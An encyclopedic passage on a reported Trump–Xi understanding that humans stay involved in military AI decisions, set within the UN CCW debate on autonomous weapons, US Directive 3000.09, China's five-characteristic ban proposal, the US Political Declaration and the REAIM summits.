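# The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI and the international debate on autonomous weapons

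## The understanding in brief and the terms of the debate

For more than a decade governments have argued over how far armed forces may let machines decide whom and what to attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with artificial intelligence (AI), and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree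 to more talks* (2026). "Understanding" is the safest word for what Trump and Xi reached, because no joint text has come to light. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against incoming missiles and aircraft, has worked this way since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), a legal study, treats it as perhaps the best-known example. The gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. By switching it on, the crew decides that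 it should fire at anything that comes into range and fits a profile people wrote beforehand.

A remotely flown drone has nobody aboard, but its operator still decides when to strike, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon may set an area and a target description and leave the rest to the system (The Jerusalem Post, *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*). Article 36 (2024), a British organisation that works on weapons law, considers the key feature of autonomous weapons to be that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike after the last human decision. The person who activates such a weapon therefore does not know precisely what it will hit.

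None of this requires AI. The Phalanx entered service decades before modern machine learning, and many weapons that use AI cannot attack without a person's order. A promise about military AI, such as the one Bessent described, would therefore only partly overlap with a rule about autonomous weapons, such as diplomats have sought in Geneva. Phalanx-type systems have mostly faced missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians, but Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets in more varied surroundings.

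Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. The usual term in the UN talks is "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, although Article 36 and many delegations consider "lethal" unnecessary, since death is an effect of using a weapon and many weapons also wound people or wreck objects. In September 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a UN transcript of the session, he also explained an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". If officers have themselves identified a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, the weapon does not count as autonomous under the text just because it selects which vehicles in that formation to attack. It does count as autonomous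 if they send it to look for any vehicle of a certain class.

Ireland saw a loophole there. Its delegate argued, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that the officer's assessment of the formation becomes more outdated the longer and farther a weapon travels. A formation that was purely military at launch may have moved into a village an hour later.

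### AI that recommends targets, and AI in nuclear command

Much of the AI now entering the targeting process is in decision-support systems, which give people assessments, predictions and recommendations but apply no force themselves. For example, a program might sift surveillance images and list buildings as probable weapons stores, and an officer then decides whether to order a strike. Sari distinguishes such programs from autonomous weapons on two grounds. First, an autonomous weapon is legally a weapon, so the rules on weapons apply to it directly. Second, it is a deployed machine with limited sensors and computing power, and for the foreseeable future it will probably do only the last steps of targeting, such as matching an object against a profile, while headquarters do the earlier and larger part.

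A person may approve every strike and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the target. If the list of targets is long and time is short, approval can become a formality. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The Geneva talks on LAWS do not regulate decision support as such. Bessent's account mentions military decisions in general, so it could cover decision support.

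Nuclear command is a separate matter. The term covers the sensors, communication links, plans and procedures through which a leader learns of an attack and can order a nuclear launch. AI could sort satellite data or draft options for a president within such a system without having any power to fire, but errors can still be deadly. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement set no rule for the warning systems that inform that decision. The CCW concerns conventional weapons.

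### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners describe the human role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

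A crew can switch the same gun between these arrangements. The crew could require an officer's approval before each burst, but a missile that skims the sea leaves only seconds to respond, and the delay might let it hit the ship. So the crew lets the system fire on its own and stands ready to switch it off. Whether this amounts to control depends on how much the supervisor can see and how fast they can react. An operator who supervises a distant drone by radio is out of the loop as soon as an enemy jams the link, unless the drone's makers have programmed it to break off its attack.

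The three labels describe the moment of attack and leave out people's earlier decisions. Sari argues that even in a genuinely autonomous system, neither identification nor selection is fully automatic, because humans chose the category of target that the machine looks for. In that sense, a human is "involved" in every attack by every weapon now in use, including one that flies out of radio contact and selects its own target. A rule requiring human involvement therefore restricts very little unless it specifies when humans must be involved and what power they have to refuse an attack.

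Diplomats in Geneva tried to define human control without fixing where in the loop a person must be. For much of the negotiation their phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning control that varies with the weapon and the situation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, listed measures under that heading. States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate the system in time or build in self-destruction. The system should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. Most of these are limits that people set in advance, so a weapon could satisfy them with nobody in the loop when it fires.

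### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs all weapons, including autonomous ones. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must call off an attack if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or that cause unnecessary suffering, are illegal no matter who uses them. All these duties fall on states and people, not machines, and a commander cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

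How a person fulfils these duties when using an autonomous weapon is disputed, most clearly in the case of the duty to verify targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, suggests that the operator must complete the check before launch. Sari argues instead that the duty applies to the specific person or object under attack, and that an operator who sends a system to look for armoured vehicles in a valley has not yet identified one. On this reading, the operator cannot fully discharge the duty before the system finds a target. The assessment of proportionality also depends on the answer, because an attacker cannot weigh the harm around a target before knowing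 what the target is.

The problem hardly arises for the Phalanx, because a missile in flight is a military object by its nature and will still be one when the shells reach it. Other objects are military only for a time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. People are even harder to classify, because the law protects a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and the sensor must detect that change. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at humans would not pose a significant risk of violations. It therefore wants a treaty to add to existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

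Russia takes the opposite view. It told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The disagreement is partly about gaps in the law and partly about trust. If commanders apply the present rules conscientiously, many of the strikes that worry the ICRC are already unlawful. A specific ban would remove the need to argue over each case, but it would also forbid some uses that a careful commander could have made lawful.

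States also do not all accept the same law. China has joined Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, though Sari treats the duty of verification as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, stated for the record in Geneva that accepting the experts' text did not mean it agreed that the wording reflected settled customary law.

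### Treaty, declaration and oral understanding

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a state that breaks it violates international law. The CCW sets its rules in protocols, each covering a kind of weapon or a related problem. Protocol IV of 1995, for example, bans lasers designed to blind. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for those that have. If the United States, Russia and China stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would not restrict their arsenals.

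A political declaration is a public text that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. Others can cite it when a government departs from it, but no court will enforce it. Adopting such a text by consensus does not make it law either. When the Geneva expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument in September 2026, Turkey joined on the stated condition that they created no new legal obligations.

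An oral understanding between leaders can in principle bind their countries. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. The test is whether the speakers meant to bind their states legally, and nothing in Bessent's account suggests that Trump and Xi did. Without a common text, each government can describe the result in its own readout, a summary that the other has not signed, and either can drop the understanding without notice. One advantage over a treaty is that the two leaders could reach the understanding in a single meeting, without a vote in the US Senate.

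### Where governments take these decisions

**The CCW** has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which all parties may attend, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Government of the Netherlands points out that the parties include all major military powers, which is the main reason to accept the veto.

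**The UN General Assembly** decides by vote, and its disarmament committee, the First Committee, needs only a majority. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. A 2025 text cited by the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) calls on the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly can open treaty talks over the objections of powerful states, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

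**REAIM and the Political Declaration** are both voluntary. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and each government chose whether to endorse the closing document. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 and invited other governments to join. Both cover military AI broadly, including decision support.

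**Leaders' meetings** need the consent of only the two governments involved, and they can cover topics from drones to nuclear launch. Outsiders learn the result from readouts and interviews with officials. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami.

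## From 2012 to 2022: how Washington and Beijing defined the problem in the UN talks

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held an informal meeting of experts in each of the next three years. In 2016 they handed the subject to the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The United States had adopted a written policy on such weapons five years earlier, and China had already called for a binding protocol. The two governments defined the problem in nearly opposite ways. The American definition includes guns that warships have carried since 1980 and comes with no ban, while China proposed banning only a kind of weapon so extreme that perhaps nobody has built one.

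### The Geneva talks up to 2022

The expert group agreed on principles much sooner than on what to do with them. According to Digital Watch, the delegates' discussions in 2018 produced four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further talks on how existing law applies and how people and machines interact, or no new legal measures. They discussed the same four in 2019 without choosing one, but that year the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which did not require any state to give up a weapon. Under these, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should assess and reduce the risks while designing them.

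The group next had to turn the principles into recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years to review the convention. Its 2020 and 2021 rounds both ended without agreed recommendations. At the conference, in December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move toward legally binding rules, The Japan Times reported. The parties agreed only that the experts should keep meeting. The experts met for ten days in 2022 and adopted a short report, which reaffirmed that a state is responsible for unlawful acts involving these weapons and recommended more work.

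Bode et al. (2023) compared how China, Russia and the United States had behaved in these talks and in their own weapons programmes. They thought global rules were still possible, but only if one or more governments took the lead outside the CCW, as Canada had done for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Washington's position in Geneva grew out of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it in January 2023, and the Political Declaration of that year drew on the same policy. The directive binds the department's own staff and forces, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

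The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". The 2012 original had "human operator", but the change means little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition includes weapons that a crew can override, such as a gun with a human on the loop.

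A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets that an operator has already selected. The software may find, track and rank targets, and may even time the shot, as long as a person decides which ones to attack. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew has done what it can to ensure that the seeker will find only the chosen aircraft. The operator may also select a particular formation, or "specific target group", which is similar to the exception that Robert in den Bosch explained to the Geneva experts in 2026.

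Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States called the term flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. It argued that less human involvement is sometimes better, because a machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than any gunner.

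American officials also distinguished judgment from control, so they kept campaigners' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", out of their own policies. They gave the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but uses almost no judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes it recommends. Automating routine tasks, on the other hand, might free an operator to think about the wider situation. The distinction is fair, but judgment happens in a person's head, so an outside inspector would find it even harder to check than control.

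Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and try to fool it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

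### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development starts and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

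In the first review, reviewers check that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second, they look for test results, training and a full legal review. The weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change substantially.

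Four kinds of system skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at objects;
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again firing only at objects;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

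The Phalanx belongs in the second group. Exempt systems must still meet the standard on human judgment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

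The directive therefore prohibits no type of weapon. Officials could approve even a drone that searched for enemy soldiers and attacked them by itself, provided it satisfied them in two rounds of review. The 2023 revision did not change this. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to advise the reviewers, but no major new limits. The campaigner Mary Wareham told the outlet that the revision was "not a policy of self-restraint". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise judged that the revision clarified the policy without changing much of its substance.

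### Whether the directive is still in force

The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No new version is publicly known, and the 2023 text remains the policy until one replaces it.

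The update could loosen the rules or tighten them. In the memorandum, Trump complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI. He also required that people be able to monitor AI systems and take corrective action. He asked for a directive that respects the chain of command, but the memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

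Other evidence from 2026 points towards loosening. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that early in the year the Pentagon decided that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. In October NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered a congressional watchdog's findings. Officials had acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The directive requires AI in weapons to conform to the department's ethical principles, so it could formally remain in force while some programmes ignored part of it.

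Some senators want to make the policy harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law, the Arms Control Association reported. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill did not specify what human judgment would look like.

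### The American case against a treaty

American diplomats argued throughout that existing law was enough. In a 2020 statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the US delegation said it was "not persuaded" that a new treaty was necessary, because humanitarian law already regulated these weapons coherently. It added that technology was moving too fast to predict, and that a treaty might write into law conclusions that would soon be obsolete. It said states should settle the substance before the legal form.

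Instead, the delegation wanted to build on the guiding principles by collecting good practices. A state might promise to test a weapon thoroughly, train its crews, consult lawyers throughout development and keep a clear chain of command. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed such a document, filed as CCW GGE (2022). It would have helped governments that wanted to behave responsibly, but none would have had to accept it.

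American officials also made a humanitarian argument, warning that new restrictions could favour "dumb" weapons over "smart" ones and leave civilians worse off. For example, an army that wants to destroy a rocket launcher at the edge of a town could shell the area or use a munition that recognises the launcher and attacks only that. If a treaty banned the munition, the army might shell the area instead. The officials also suggested that existing law may encourage the use of autonomous weapons where they are more precise.

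As evidence, they cited the Phalanx, the naval air defence system Aegis and the land-based Patriot, which armed forces had used for decades "without legal controversy". The legal point is true, but Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. These systems mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, so their record is little guide to how well a machine would pick out a launcher among parked lorries. The argument also assumes that the army would have attacked either way. If commanders with cheap, precise weapons ordered strikes they would otherwise have forgone, civilians could be worse off even though each strike was more accurate.

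The United States eventually accepted a list of banned weapons. Under draft articles it first proposed with several allies in 2023, states would renounce autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, those whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, and those whose attacks commanders would not be responsible for. International humanitarian law already prohibits the first two, and the ban on the third follows from the principle that people are responsible for attacks.

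### China's call for a ban on use

China's early position sounded more ambitious. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons and urged states to agree on a definition. On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it wanted a protocol that would ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons and let states go on developing them.

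China's model was the CCW's Protocol IV on blinding lasers, which has a similar gap. It bans using or transferring the lasers but not developing or possessing them. The gap matters more for autonomous weapons. An army could legally build and store thousands of them, and its opponents would have only its word that the weapons would stay in storage during a war. That would give the opponents a strong reason to build their own.

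Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, brought a broader paper to the Sixth Review Conference on 13 December 2021, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covered all military AI and urged governments, especially those of major powers, not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them.

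The paper contained no new proposal for a ban. A writer at the technology site The Next Web called it "gibberish" in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). The headline was accurate, though no position paper could have prevented China from building them. The paper did publicly commit China to the idea that people should be able to halt a weapon, and China built on that idea the following year.

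### The five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* of 9 August 2022 sorted autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. China had used almost the same list in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general.

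The list leaves out a lot. For example, it would not cover a drone that circles over an area and dives into the first enemy radar it detects, if the drone has no radio link, so its crew cannot call it back, and its software does not change after it leaves the factory. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that China bought in the 1990s, works roughly this way.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2022 paper | Does the radar-hunting drone have it? |
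|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, setting or target | No, it attacks only radars |
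| Evolution | It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expected | No, its software is fixed |

A weapon needs all five characteristics to fall under the proposed ban. Although the paper introduces the list as "include but not limited to", which might suggest that it is only illustrative, the next paragraph proposes a legal prohibition for systems "with all of the five characteristics". No passage suggests that three or four would be enough. If states later added a sixth condition, the ban would become even narrower.

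The ban therefore does not cover the drone, even though nobody can stop it. Software that kept learning in flight would not change this, because the drone would still attack only radars. The drone is not "acceptable" in China's terms either, since acceptable weapons always remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. The paper sets no rule for the drone or any other weapon that falls between the two categories.

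Critics consider the Chinese definition too narrow to restrict any real weapon, and its wording supports their view. Humanitarian law already forbids the use of a machine that kills regardless of its target, because such a machine is indiscriminate. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop and that developed in ways they did not expect, not least because it might attack their own troops. China could therefore sign a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it was likely to want. In 2018 Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, described the position as "strategic ambiguity" that allowed Beijing to present itself as a supporter of a ban while its armed forces kept developing autonomous weapons.

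China has not answered this criticism directly, but it defended a narrow definition in the working paper. It argued that because much of the technology also has civilian uses, a broader discussion would produce more disagreements and be less likely to reach a result. It also argued that an attack has several stages, from observing to acting, and that a weapon that is autonomous in some of them does not necessarily strike indiscriminately. China therefore feared that a general ban would weaken legitimate defence and even hinder peaceful uses of the technology. Acceptable weapons would still face rules, which would be stricter or looser depending on how autonomous the weapons were and where forces used them, though each state would choose its own measures. China also invited more specific criteria for "autonomy" and "evolution", which left some room to negotiate.

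These are reasonable grounds for not banning every autonomous weapon, but they do not explain why a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. A ban on any lethal weapon that selects its own targets and that nobody can stop would still allow reconnaissance drones and supervised air defences, but would cover the radar-hunting drone.

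## From 2023 to February 2026: the US Political Declaration and the three REAIM summits

By 2022 the Geneva talks had produced principles but no rules, and some governments looked for faster progress elsewhere. On 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the United States announced its Political Declaration, and the governments at the summit agreed on a separate text, the Call to Action. The United States wrote the Declaration and convened the governments that endorsed it, while the Netherlands and South Korea led REAIM.

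China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Declaration. Three years later, the United States had let the Declaration become inactive, and neither country endorsed the text of the third REAIM summit.

### What governments undertake when they endorse the Declaration

From November 2023, governments endorsed a revised version of the Declaration, which has ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) published the text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped to develop the Declaration. Steene and Jenks stress that the term "military AI capabilities" covers decision support, intelligence analysis and even payroll software, as well as weapons.

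Suppose an air force buys a program that searches drone video for rocket launchers. A government that has endorsed the Declaration should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that its air force uses the program lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the program's development and deployment, because its mistakes could kill people. Engineers should give it a well-defined use, test it rigorously for that use throughout its service life, and document their methods and data so that the air force's staff can audit them. If the program keeps learning from new footage, someone should check that its safety features still work.

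The people who use the program need enough training to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias. The force should also try to minimise unintended bias and prepare for failures, for example by being able to switch the program off if it does something unintended.

The Declaration's measures leave governments a lot of freedom. Legal review is listed only as an example of an appropriate step, and senior officials' duty of oversight covers development and deployment but not use. Steene and Jenks give the two reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of this oversight. They add that the auditing measure does not require access for anyone outside the defence establishment. The Declaration refers to "unintended" bias because armed forces sometimes want a bias, for example in a promotion system that favours air defence officers.

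Endorsing governments also promise to carry out the measures, announce their commitment publicly, release "appropriate information" about their progress and continue discussions. The Declaration sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The February draft had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* listed in full. The drafters moved the point about continued discussions to the closing commitments, deleted the one about nuclear weapons, and reworded several others.

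| Subject | February 2023 draft | November 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on their use | No provision |
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise appropriate care |
| Switching systems off | Designers build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
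| Exports | Governments discuss how to apply the practices to AI they export | No provision |
| Automation bias | No provision | Training should reduce the risk |
| Protecting civilians | Legal review only | Governments also consider how AI could improve protection |

The nuclear clause had been the most newsworthy part of the draft, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* led with it. The clause called for human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended it beyond the launch order. A government that let software alone judge whether enemy missiles were on their way would depart from the clause, even if a president then decided how to respond.

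Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion. American policy had not changed, since the United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for such decisions. One possible reason is that the clause concerned only a handful of nuclear-armed states, while American diplomats wanted as many endorsements as possible.

The change on human judgment attracted less attention but matters more for autonomous weapons. The deleted phrase was the central standard of Directive 3000.09. The Declaration still refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control" and includes a measure on training people to make "context-informed judgments", but neither requires a person to approve or supervise an attack. A government could endorse the Declaration and still field a drone that chose and attacked its own targets, as long as it had tested the drone, reviewed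 its legality, trained the crew and prepared for malfunctions. The United States still had the directive, but an endorsing government with no such policy had made no specific commitment on human judgment.

### Endorsements, and what happened under Trump

For months the Declaration had no public supporters apart from the United States. At the end of October 2023, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, reported that Washington had not yet announced any endorsements. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Later that month, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47. By October 2024 it was close to 60, according to remarks by Kathleen Hicks reported in DefenseScoop (2024).

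Most major American allies joined, along with some less obvious countries such as Libya, but China did not. Wang, reporting for the South China Morning Post in November 2023, noted China's absence and quoted no official reason for it.

The State Department held the first meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The participants planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

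The Political Declaration process stopped after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026). There is no public sign that the United States has formally withdrawn its endorsement. The text therefore stands, and other governments can still follow it, but the United States no longer convenes them.

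The administration's policy documents also moved away from the Declaration's approach. Just Security reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle and called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, as Fudan University (2026) noted. The memorandum was internal US policy, so rescinding it did not by itself end the Declaration.

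### The Hague, February 2023

The first REAIM summit brought about 2,000 delegates to The Hague, including officials, executives, academics and campaigners, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The Dutch foreign minister told the closing event that the delegates came from more than 80 countries and that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), but the official list from the Government of the Netherlands has 57 names. The list includes China and the United States but not Brazil, India, Israel or South Africa. The organisers had not invited Russia.

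The Call to Action, published by REAIM (2023), has 25 points, most of them about learning and discussion. Governments acknowledged that they could not fully foresee how AI would affect warfare. They encouraged one another to write national strategies, train personnel, fund research and share good practices. They also recognised that armed forces may fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it too early.

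The endorsing governments promised to ensure that people "remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI". A government could keep this promise while letting a machine choose a target, as long as a commander answered for the result. The text also supports "human oversight" of AI systems, but immediately adds that people have limited time and capacity. It does not mention weapons of any kind, including nuclear weapons.

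That vagueness probably helped the text win support from both Washington and Beijing, but it also drew immediate criticism. Courthouse News pointed out that the pledge fell short of the restrictions in treaties on other weapons, and reported that about twenty countries at the summit had not signed it.

The summit's most lasting result may have been the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Netherlands set up to advise governments. Its September 2025 report shaped the third summit.

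### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. Representatives of 96 countries attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. According to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states supported the closing text, the Blueprint for Action.

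The United States supported the Seoul summit's text. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial dialogue but did not support the text (Daum, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, 2024). The organisers again left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*).

The Blueprint, published by REAIM (2024), was more specific than the Call to Action. It named the uses of AI that most needed attention, including weapons, cyber operations and decision support in combat. It called for legal reviews, testing and confidence-building measures, and added that none of this should hamper research and innovation. It also acknowledged the Political Declaration as one of several useful initiatives.

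Its language on the human role was stronger too. It said that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that states should maintain "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using military AI. That includes measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", a phrase that combined the Americans' preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control". But the text left each government to decide what involvement was appropriate.

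The Blueprint also revived the nuclear clause from the February 2023 draft of the Declaration, almost word for word. The headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) made the Blueprint sound stricter than it was. The document did not ban anything, and the clause took up half of one of its twenty paragraphs. The clause's wording was still broad, again covering actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out.

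### A Coruña, February 2026

The organisers had planned the third summit for September 2025 but postponed it to 4 and 5 February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). It took place in A Coruña, Spain, with about 1,200 participants (heise, *Artificial Intelligence*). The American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

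Pandey (2026) reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the closing text when the summit ended. Others joined later, and the official list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45 names. Neither the United States nor China is among them.

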